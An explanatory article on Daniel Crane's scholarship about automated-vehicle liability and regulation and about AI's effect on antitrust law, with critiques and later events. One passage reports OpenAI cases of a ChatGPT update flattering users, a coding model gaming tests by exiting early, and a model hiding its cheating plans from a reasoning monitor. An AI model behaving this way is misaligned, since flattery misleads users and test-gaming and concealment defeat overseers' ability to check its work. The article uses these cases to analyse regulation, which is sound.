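Crane and colleagues covered automated vehicles, whose software does some or all of the driving, and connected vehicles, which exchange data with other vehicles or roadside equipment. They expected regulation to determine which business models reached the market. California's draft rules of December 2015, for example, required a licensed driver in the car. Carmakers adding automatic features to ordinary cars could comply, but the requirement conflicted with Google's plan to develop a car without a steering wheel.

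### Federal standards and state lawsuits

Federal law sets safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers and their courts hear most lawsuits over accidents. Under federal preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Under the 1966 vehicle safety act, a state standard must be identical to any federal standard that covers the same aspect of performance. The act also preserves common-law liability, so a carmaker that meets every federal standard may still lose a lawsuit.

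Two Supreme Court decisions make the boundary hard to find. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court voted five to four to block a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraints, and the suit would have frustrated that plan. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court unanimously allowed a claim that a rear seat should have had a shoulder belt as well as a lap belt. The same federal standard had let carmakers install a lap belt alone or both, but giving them that choice was not an important aim of the regulators.

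Suppose a future standard lets carmakers detect obstacles with cameras alone or with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An injured pedestrian sues, arguing that the car needed lidar. *Geier* could block the suit if regulators wanted carmakers to try different methods, but *Williamson* would help the pedestrian if regulators had merely thought lidar too expensive to require. A carmaker that follows the standard can't be sure which case a court will apply.

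### Who pays after a crash

Drivers and their insurers bear most of the cost of crashes today. The survey cites a statistic that driver error causes about 90% of accidents and a defective vehicle alone causes only 2%. As software takes over the driving, more of the cost should move to carmakers and their suppliers through products liability, the legal responsibility of makers and sellers for harm from defective products. Their share could rise even as the total cost falls. For example, if crashes fell from 100 to 20 and defects caused four of the 20, the share caused by defects would rise from 2% to 20%, but the number would only double, from two to four.

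The next question is which company pays for a crash. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American case law, covers the liability of companies that make component parts. For example, a car travelling at 70 miles an hour might need about 85 metres to stop. If its forward sensor detects a stalled truck only 60 metres ahead, the car will hit it.

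In one version of the crash, the supplier designed the sensor to have a range of 150 metres, but a bad solder joint cut this unit's range to 60. The sensor departs from its design, so it is defective in itself. The supplier is liable for the harm the defect caused, even if it made the part as carefully as possible. The carmaker is liable too, because it sold a car containing the defect.

In another version, the sensor works as intended, but the supplier built it for city driving, with a range of 60 metres, and the carmaker put it in a car that drives itself on highways. The defect is then in the car's design. The supplier is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the sensor into that design, the integration made the car defective, and the defect caused the harm. A supplier that only sold a standard part is normally not liable, but one whose engineers helped choose the sensor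 for highway use may share liability. The truck and the missing 25 metres are the same in both versions, so liability depends on engineering records and on what each company did during the design.

Courts in some states follow older rules, and companies can agree by contract who ultimately bears the loss. Crane and colleagues therefore expected carmakers and software suppliers to bargain harder over those terms.

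They thought private insurers could cover most of these risks without government help. Hacking was the hardest risk to price, since insurers have trouble predicting deliberate attacks and the law on who pays is unsettled. Courts have often held that a criminal's act breaks the chain of responsibility, which would leave victims and their own insurers to bear the loss. But a court might blame the carmaker for leaving the car open to attack.

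Connected vehicles raised a different problem. A device that warns other cars of your position does little for you until those cars have one too, so the first buyers pay for benefits that mostly come later and go to others. Roadside equipment would cost more than $50,000 per traffic signal. These network effects might justify tax credits, caps on liability or a federal mandate, but the authors did not choose among them.

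### How the findings have fared

The prediction about regulation has held up well. California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. Tesla chose Texas, where the rules were looser, to launch its robotaxis in June 2025.

Liability is moving as the authors expected, but slowly. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and the driver responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the award was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Because Autopilot requires an attentive driver, the case is more relevant to shared control than to cars with nobody at the wheel. The preemption problem also remained unresolved after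 the survey, since Congress had passed no general law on automated vehicles by the end of 2025.

The chapters on connected vehicles are now out of date. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission reassigned more than half of the connected-vehicle radio band to Wi-Fi, and in 2023 federal safety regulators withdrew their proposal to require the communication equipment in new cars. Robotaxis entered public service using their own sensors and maps, which weakens the case for subsidising a roadside network on the grounds that automation requires one.

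### The *Journal of Law and Mobility*

Crane, Logue and Pilz continued to work together after the survey. In June 2018 the law school and Mcity launched a Law and Mobility Project, with an online journal, a speaker series and an annual conference. Mcity (2018) named Crane and Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in driverless-vehicle law at the University of South Carolina, as the journal's first editors-in-chief, with Logue and Pilz on its board. The project's partners included Governor Snyder, whose signing of the 2014 bill Crane had ridiculed.

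The project is now the Law and Mobility Program, still run jointly with Mcity. According to the University of Michigan Law School, the program's research also covers commercial space travel and human trafficking in transport. Crane appears to have no formal post in it today, since the school's July 2026 directory listed only his chair.

His opening essay, *The Future of Law and Mobility* (2018), defends giving the field its own journal. In 1996 the federal judge Frank Easterbrook had mocked courses on Internet law by comparing them to a course on "the law of the horse". Cases about horses involve sales, injuries, racing and veterinary care, and he argued that students learn more from the general rules on contracts and torts than from a collection of horse cases.

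Crane accepted this for some technologies. Air conditioning changed where Americans lived and therefore who won elections, but people caused those changes by moving, and lawmakers could have done little about them without restricting air conditioners. The Internet was different because decisions about tax, copyright and privacy helped shape it. He expected automated transport to resemble the Internet, with separate legal choices affecting one another.

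Crane overstated the Internet example. He wrote that tax policy made Amazon dominant, that copyright policy did the same for Google, and that weak data protection did so for Facebook. Yet later in the essay he called scale economies and network effects the key facts behind such companies' rise. Both claims can be true if the law only strengthened existing economic advantages, but then "made" is too strong a word.

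His three examples show what he meant by legal choices affecting one another. About half of Americans' encounters with the police are traffic stops. Cars that obey traffic law would give officers fewer reasons to stop anyone, which might reduce racial conflict but would also remove a common way of finding evidence of other crimes. Police might ask for remote access to vehicles instead. Constitutional search rules also distinguish drivers from passengers and owners from guests, and those distinctions are hard to apply when nobody drives and a company owns the car.

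The change in ownership also means legislators will have to decide which duties apply to a shared robotaxi. It falls somewhere between a private car, which is largely its owner's space, and public transport, which must generally accept all passengers without discrimination.

Competition connects the examples. A strict privacy rule, adopted to protect passengers from police searches, could also give the operator of the largest fleet a reason to refuse to share its data with rivals. This example is Crane's best answer to Easterbrook, because studying the general law of either privacy or competition would not reveal that effect.

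### The forecast of a few dominant fleets

Crane expected shared fleets to replace much private car ownership, and a monopoly or a small group of companies to control those fleets. A larger fleet is more likely to have a car near each customer, and its cars collect more data for improving the software. He acknowledged that regulators might counter this advantage by requiring companies to share information or connect their services, but warned that such requirements could weaken the incentive to invest. He has since made a similar but broader claim about AI and the whole economy.

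A larger fleet is more likely to have a car near each passenger, but this advantage shrinks as fleets grow. If idle cars are scattered at random, with an average of one per square kilometre, the nearest is on average 500 metres away. A fleet four times as dense cuts that to 250 metres, and one sixteen times as dense cuts it to 125. The second fourfold expansion saves half as much distance as the first and requires four times as many extra cars. A large city could therefore support several fleets with similar waiting times, while a small town might support only one.

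At the start of 2026, the American market was about as concentrated as Crane had predicted. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, ran by far the largest driverless service. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox were well behind, and General Motors had left. But a new industry with enormous development costs would probably have few firms anyway, so the small number doesn't yet confirm his explanation.

Waymo's partnership with Uber also complicates the forecast. In Austin and Atlanta, customers order Waymo's cars through Uber's app, which can offer rides from other fleets too. If that arrangement spreads, the company that runs the app may have the strongest network effects, and several fleets could compete for riders on it. The other half of the forecast is still far from coming true, because most American households own a car.

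## Artificial intelligence and the future of competition law

In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*, Crane (2024) extended his 2018 forecast of a few dominant vehicle fleets to most of the economy. He thinks that AI and related technologies will make competition between firms less useful and harder to preserve, and that antitrust law as we know it may collapse within years or decades.

Crane took his title and much of his technical forecast from *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the writer Michael Bhaskar. Suleyman expects AI and synthetic biology to advance alongside robotics, quantum computing, cheap clean energy and eventually nanotechnology. These are general-purpose technologies, which change many industries, as electricity did. He also predicts "superstar" corporations with more power than many states. Crane adds an analysis of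 what would happen to antitrust law if Suleyman is right. His reliance on Suleyman's forecast matters because Suleyman builds and sells AI for a living, which gives him reasons to expect a great deal of it.

Crane calls his predictions bold and perhaps speculative, and he accepts that the trends may never occur. The only immediate step he recommends is to start planning.

In Crane's account, antitrust assumes that competitive markets reveal what people want and which firms can best supply it, that competition gives firms a reason to serve their customers well, that monopoly is usually avoidable, and that the law can catch firms that suppress competition. The first two assumptions explain why a country would want antitrust law, so the law could continue for a while out of habit if they no longer held. Without the other two, it would stop working.

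### What prices reveal

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could know enough to run an economy, because knowledge of what people want is scattered among them. Prices gather that knowledge when people decide what to buy. Crane thinks AI will let firms collect it directly. He gives the example of Disney, which filmed audiences in a 400-seat test cinema with infrared cameras, recorded more than a million facial variations and used a neural network to predict which films would succeed. Amazon has patented a method of shipping goods before customers order them. Firms also use AI to rate their workers and suppliers, so a giant company might no longer need outside competitors to show it where it is inefficient.

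But a camera in a cinema records only enjoyment, while a price also reflects what someone will give up. A viewer who enjoys two films may pay to see neither if the rent is due. Software can estimate such choices from past purchases, but people made those purchases at market prices, and an economy without competitive markets would stop producing that evidence. Crane answers that AI need not be perfect and only has to do better than markets, which are wasteful too. This is persuasive for a retailer deciding what to stock, but much less so for a whole economy, where prices also convey information about shortages and costs.

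He goes further and suggests that technology may come to shape what people want, through the information it selects for them and perhaps one day through brain implants or gene editing. Prices would then have no independent preferences to reveal. But a regulator would also find it hard to judge whether a firm was serving its customers well, and Crane's eventual remedy depends on that judgment.

### Whether a machine's goals are easy to read

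Antitrust courts mostly look at what a firm did and how it affected competition, since a manager's motives are hard to prove. Crane argues that AI reverses this, because its steps are opaque but anyone with access can inspect its objective function, the stated goal or score it is built to maximise. A regulator who can check that goal directly no longer needs competition to push the firm towards good behaviour.

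He supports this with a study of pricing programs by the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes. Programs that learned only from the prices they had charged tended towards monopoly prices, while those that also calculated what they would have earned at other prices tended towards competitive ones. Crane concludes that a program's instructions determine what it does. But both kinds of program had the same goal, profit, and differed only in how they learned, so a regulator could not have told them apart by reading their goals.

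The problem is greater with modern language models, because developers cannot simply write down the behaviour they want and instead train the model against scores that stand in for it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model had begun flattering users and endorsing their bad ideas. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, and concluded that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. That March, OpenAI researchers had reported a related failure in which a model being trained to write code that passed a set of tests sometimes made the program quit early in a way that counted as a pass. In both cases, even if OpenAI had accurately described its aims to a regulator, the regulator would still have had to observe the models' behaviour to find the fault.

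Crane concedes in a footnote that knowing an AI's objective does not make its outputs easy to predict. This weakens his main text more than he acknowledges, because he writes there that a regulator who understands the objective knows all it needs to know.

Crane also overstates how opaque these systems are. The OpenAI researchers caught the cheating by having a second model read the first one's written reasoning. The method has limits, because a model penalised for openly planning to cheat learned to hide the plan and kept cheating. But the steps were still partly visible, and some of the goals were less clear than Crane assumes.

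### How many firms will be left

Crane's third argument is about size. An AI system with more users collects more data, which improves it and attracts more users. He sees no obvious limit to this cycle and expects whoever starts first to keep the lead. Despite Microsoft's wealth, its search engine, Bing, could not catch Google. AI may also help a firm move from one industry into another. In Crane's illustration, a system designed to write insurance learns to prevent fires, then to build homes, then cars, then aircraft.

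People made similar predictions about railways and heavy industry in the 1890s, and courts rejected them. Crane replies that economies of scale ran out fairly early in those industries, so the government could break up Standard Oil, and later AT&T, with little loss. He doubts that voters would accept breaking up an AI company if it meant losing new medicines and much cheaper goods. He does not claim that today's technology giants will be the survivors, and he allows that returns to scale may flatten.

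The makers of AI models have not followed this path so far. OpenAI had a clear lead when it released ChatGPT in late 2022. A self-reinforcing advantage should have widened that lead, but by late 2026 Anthropic and Google were also selling models at or near the frontier. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best of these are some months behind the leaders. Crane was right that a single system would learn to do many kinds of work, but several companies now have such systems, and none has yet won the market.

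Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes a fuller case against expecting monopoly in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026). He writes that large platforms supply money and computing power while independent developers build the models. The developers usually deal with several platforms at once, which makes it harder for any one platform to shut out the rest. He adds that leaders in digital markets often fall. Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones, and in 2025 Apple executives attributed a drop in searches on its Safari browser to AI tools. The Safari example weakens Crane's use of Bing, because Google's most serious challenger in search turned out to be a different kind of product.

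Barnett's history is weaker evidence than he suggests, however, because the leading firms can change while their number stays small. Apple and Google displaced the old phone makers, and their software has run nearly all smartphones since. He also cites a survey in which the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% to 32% between 2014–15 and 2022, but in the same survey the share using Instagram, which has the same owner, rose from 52% to 62%.

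The supply of chips and computing power is a better reason to take Crane's forecast seriously. Slawson warns in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* that companies already dominant in semiconductors, cloud computing and operating systems could use that position to take over AI services. Google announced in February 2026 that it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects that year, about twice its 2025 total. Few companies can spend that much, and a model developer that rents its computers from a competitor has only limited independence.

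Crane was writing about decades, so the number of firms in 2026 cannot prove him wrong, but it is evidence against his claim that being first gives an AI company a lasting lead.

### Collusion and exclusion without a plan

American law punishes rivals for agreeing on prices, but not for independently arriving at the same high price. Crane adopts four scenarios from the law professors Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke. In the first, members of a cartel use software to carry out their agreement. In the second, competitors hand their pricing to the same outside program. Existing law probably covers both. It is harder to apply to the third, in which each firm separately adopts software that it expects to keep prices high, and it may not cover the fourth, in which programs told only to maximise profit learn to avoid competing. Economists have produced the fourth outcome in simulations, where programs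 learned to charge more without communicating.

Events since 2024 fit this division fairly well, with enforcers making progress on shared software while separate programs that learn to keep prices high remain largely outside the law. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. The company settled in November 2025 and agreed to stop sharing competitively sensitive information, so no court ruled on the theory. California's AB 325, a law on shared pricing algorithms, took effect on 1 January 2026. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* criticises it for targeting only explicit collusion through shared pricing.

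Crane illustrates exclusion with an ice-cream machine on a beach. Each ice cream costs the machine $1 and normally sells for $4. Its AI sets prices to maximise profit but may never go below cost. Whenever another vendor arrives with ice creams that cost $1.50, the machine drops its price to $1.10. The vendors learn to stay away, and the price returns to $4. The machine has excluded them without anyone planning it and without selling below cost.

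Crane treats the machine's hidden reasoning as a large part of the difficulty, but a court could get around it. Experts could run the same software on two simulated beaches, one with a rival vendor and one without, and compare the prices, which they can't do with a human manager. The test would show how the machine responds to entry. The rule that prices above cost are legal would still protect the machine's owner, but legislators or judges could change it. Crane mentions a proposal to freeze a monopolist's prices for 12 to 18 months after a much cheaper competitor enters. He is more convincing when he says that AI and robotics shift costs from individual units to the system as a whole. If another unit costs almost nothing to make, almost no price is below cost, so the present test for predatory pricing would find few violations.

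### Three possible responses

The first response is to keep requiring competition. Crane thinks this will work for a generation or more, partly because businesses take a long time to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity, which took about 40 years. Merger control should last longest, since two companies cannot combine without telling the government. But a firm that can grow indefinitely has no need to merge, and he doubts that the law can stop a company from growing if it does so by making better products. In the end he expects competition to survive mainly where customers insist on human work or handmade goods.

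A second possibility is for a regulator to simulate competition inside the giant firms by making each one run separate AI units, each instructed to act as though it were independent. The law would first have to change, because it treats a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiaries as a single actor that cannot conspire with itself. Crane sees little benefit in the idea. The units' AIs might learn to collude, as separate firms' AIs could. Units at successive stages of production might each add a monopoly markup, the same problem he had described in car sales. The same owners would also keep the economic power.

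That leaves regulation in place of competition, the approach governments have long taken to natural monopolies such as power networks. Crane does not think officials could use the traditional method of basing prices on costs, because a huge AI-driven firm would make hundreds of products with the same system and nobody could say how much of the system's cost belonged to each. He proposes regulating the AI's objective function instead. The law would require the AI to create the greatest total benefit and divide it among shareholders, workers and customers by a set formula.

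Suppose a monopolist makes a medical treatment for $20 a dose. One hundred patients would each pay up to $100 for a dose, and another hundred up to $50. An AI that must set a single price and maximise profit charges $100, so the firm treats only the first hundred patients and earns $8,000. A regulator then requires the AI to maximise the total gain to the firm and its patients and split it equally between them. The AI lowers the price to $47.50, and all 200 patients buy the treatment. The total gain is $11,000, of which each side gets $5,500. If the firm later cuts its cost to $10 a dose, the total rises to $13,000 and the firm's half to $6,500. Crane claims this incentive to cut costs as an advantage over traditional regulation, which guarantees a fixed profit and so gives a firm little reason to improve.

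The regulator still needs to know the firm's true cost to apply the formula. If the firm reports a cost of $24 instead of $20, the formula sets the price at $49.50 and the firm actually earns $5,900. This is the same accounting problem that led Crane to reject ordinary price regulation. The regulator must also know what the treatment is worth to patients, and a firm that can shape people's wants could increase the measured benefit by making patients want the treatment more.

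Someone also has to decide the split between owners, workers and customers. In *The Radical Challenge to the Antitrust Order*, Crane did not want officials to judge what each group deserves, and deciding the split requires the same judgement on a much larger scale. He points out that European competition law already includes a test of whether consumers receive a "fair share" of the benefits when firms defend a restrictive agreement. But that test applies to one agreement at a time and does not involve running a company.

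As a safeguard, Crane proposes that regulators approve a dominant firm's AI before its release and then monitor its outputs, using their own AI tools. Because training can produce behaviour that nobody specified, regulators would have to rely mostly on the monitoring. That makes the plan more practical, but also closer to the ordinary supervision of conduct that he expects to fail.

Price regulation may be more viable than Crane thinks. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a monopolist that charges businesses one fee for access to its AI and another for each use. If a government caps only one of the fees, the monopolist recovers the money through the other. Regulating both can raise national welfare if other policies help displaced workers find a place in the economy. The model suggests that a regulator could start with the price of AI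 itself, without regulating everything firms make with it, though the model does not solve the problem of dividing costs among hundreds of products.

### The Mackinac interview

Crane discussed the article on a podcast of the free-market Mackinac Center, which summarises his position as support for "limited, strategic, and adaptive" regulation. He said regulation should let companies use the technology but make them "accountable for what the objective function is". He also called for democratically accountable AI tools to oversee systems more intelligent than human regulators.

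This mostly fits the article. In both, Crane treats the growth of giant firms as inevitable, does not want to halt the technology, and tells regulators to look at what an AI is built to pursue. The word "limited" is harder to reconcile with the article. It could describe a rule requiring companies to disclose their AI's goals, but dictating those goals and dividing the proceeds would be among the most intrusive economic regulations in American peacetime history. "Limited" is the center's paraphrase, and Crane may have meant only that regulators should have few targets. The two accounts are consistent if regulators first require disclosure and impose control only after competition has failed.

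### Replies and the companion chapter

The most direct published reply is *The Meaning of AI and Its Implications for Antitrust Law* (2026) by Giovanna Massarotto, who teaches law at the University of Pennsylvania. She concludes that AI will not disrupt the foundations Crane describes. She spends much of the article on whether today's systems are intelligent, and describes them as very large-scale statistical prediction. Whether they are intelligent matters little to Crane's case, because a program can raise prices without thinking, and she accepts that algorithms can collude without communicating. Her historical argument is better. Telephones and computers also produced dominant companies, AT&T and IBM, and antitrust's principles survived both. Crane would say that AI's economies of scale will not run out as earlier ones did. Their disagreement depends on whether he is right about that,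 which nobody yet knows.

In *Synthetic futures and competition law*, Ioannis Lianos accepts much of Crane's account and also expects a coming wave of technologies to concentrate economic power, but he sees a more urgent need to act. He wants competition authorities to apply the precautionary principle, which allows them to act against a serious threat before they can prove harm. Barnett thinks such early action punishes offences that may never happen. Lianos's argument is awkward for Crane, who predicts an almost irreversible concentration of power yet recommends no action for now. Waiting makes sense only if early action would be useless or the forecast is too uncertain to act on. Crane partly believes both, but he does not ask whether a modest step today, such as stricter review of deals between cloud companies and AI developers, would be worthwhile as a precaution.

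Crane also wrote a chapter, "Competition Policy After the Coming Wave of General Purpose Technologies", for *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy*, a collection edited by Abbott and Schrepel. The book came out in September 2024, a month before the article, so the chapter is a companion to the article. The chapter appears among the policy responses, alongside an earlier version of Barnett's case against pre-emptive antitrust and a chapter on antimonopoly tools for regulating AI. The editors acknowledge in their *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Competition Policy* that contributors disagree about whether AI strengthens large technology companies or helps newcomers challenge them.

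Crane's faculty page at the University of Michigan Law School features both the chapter and the article, but no later work on AI. He does not appear to have published a response to Massarotto.
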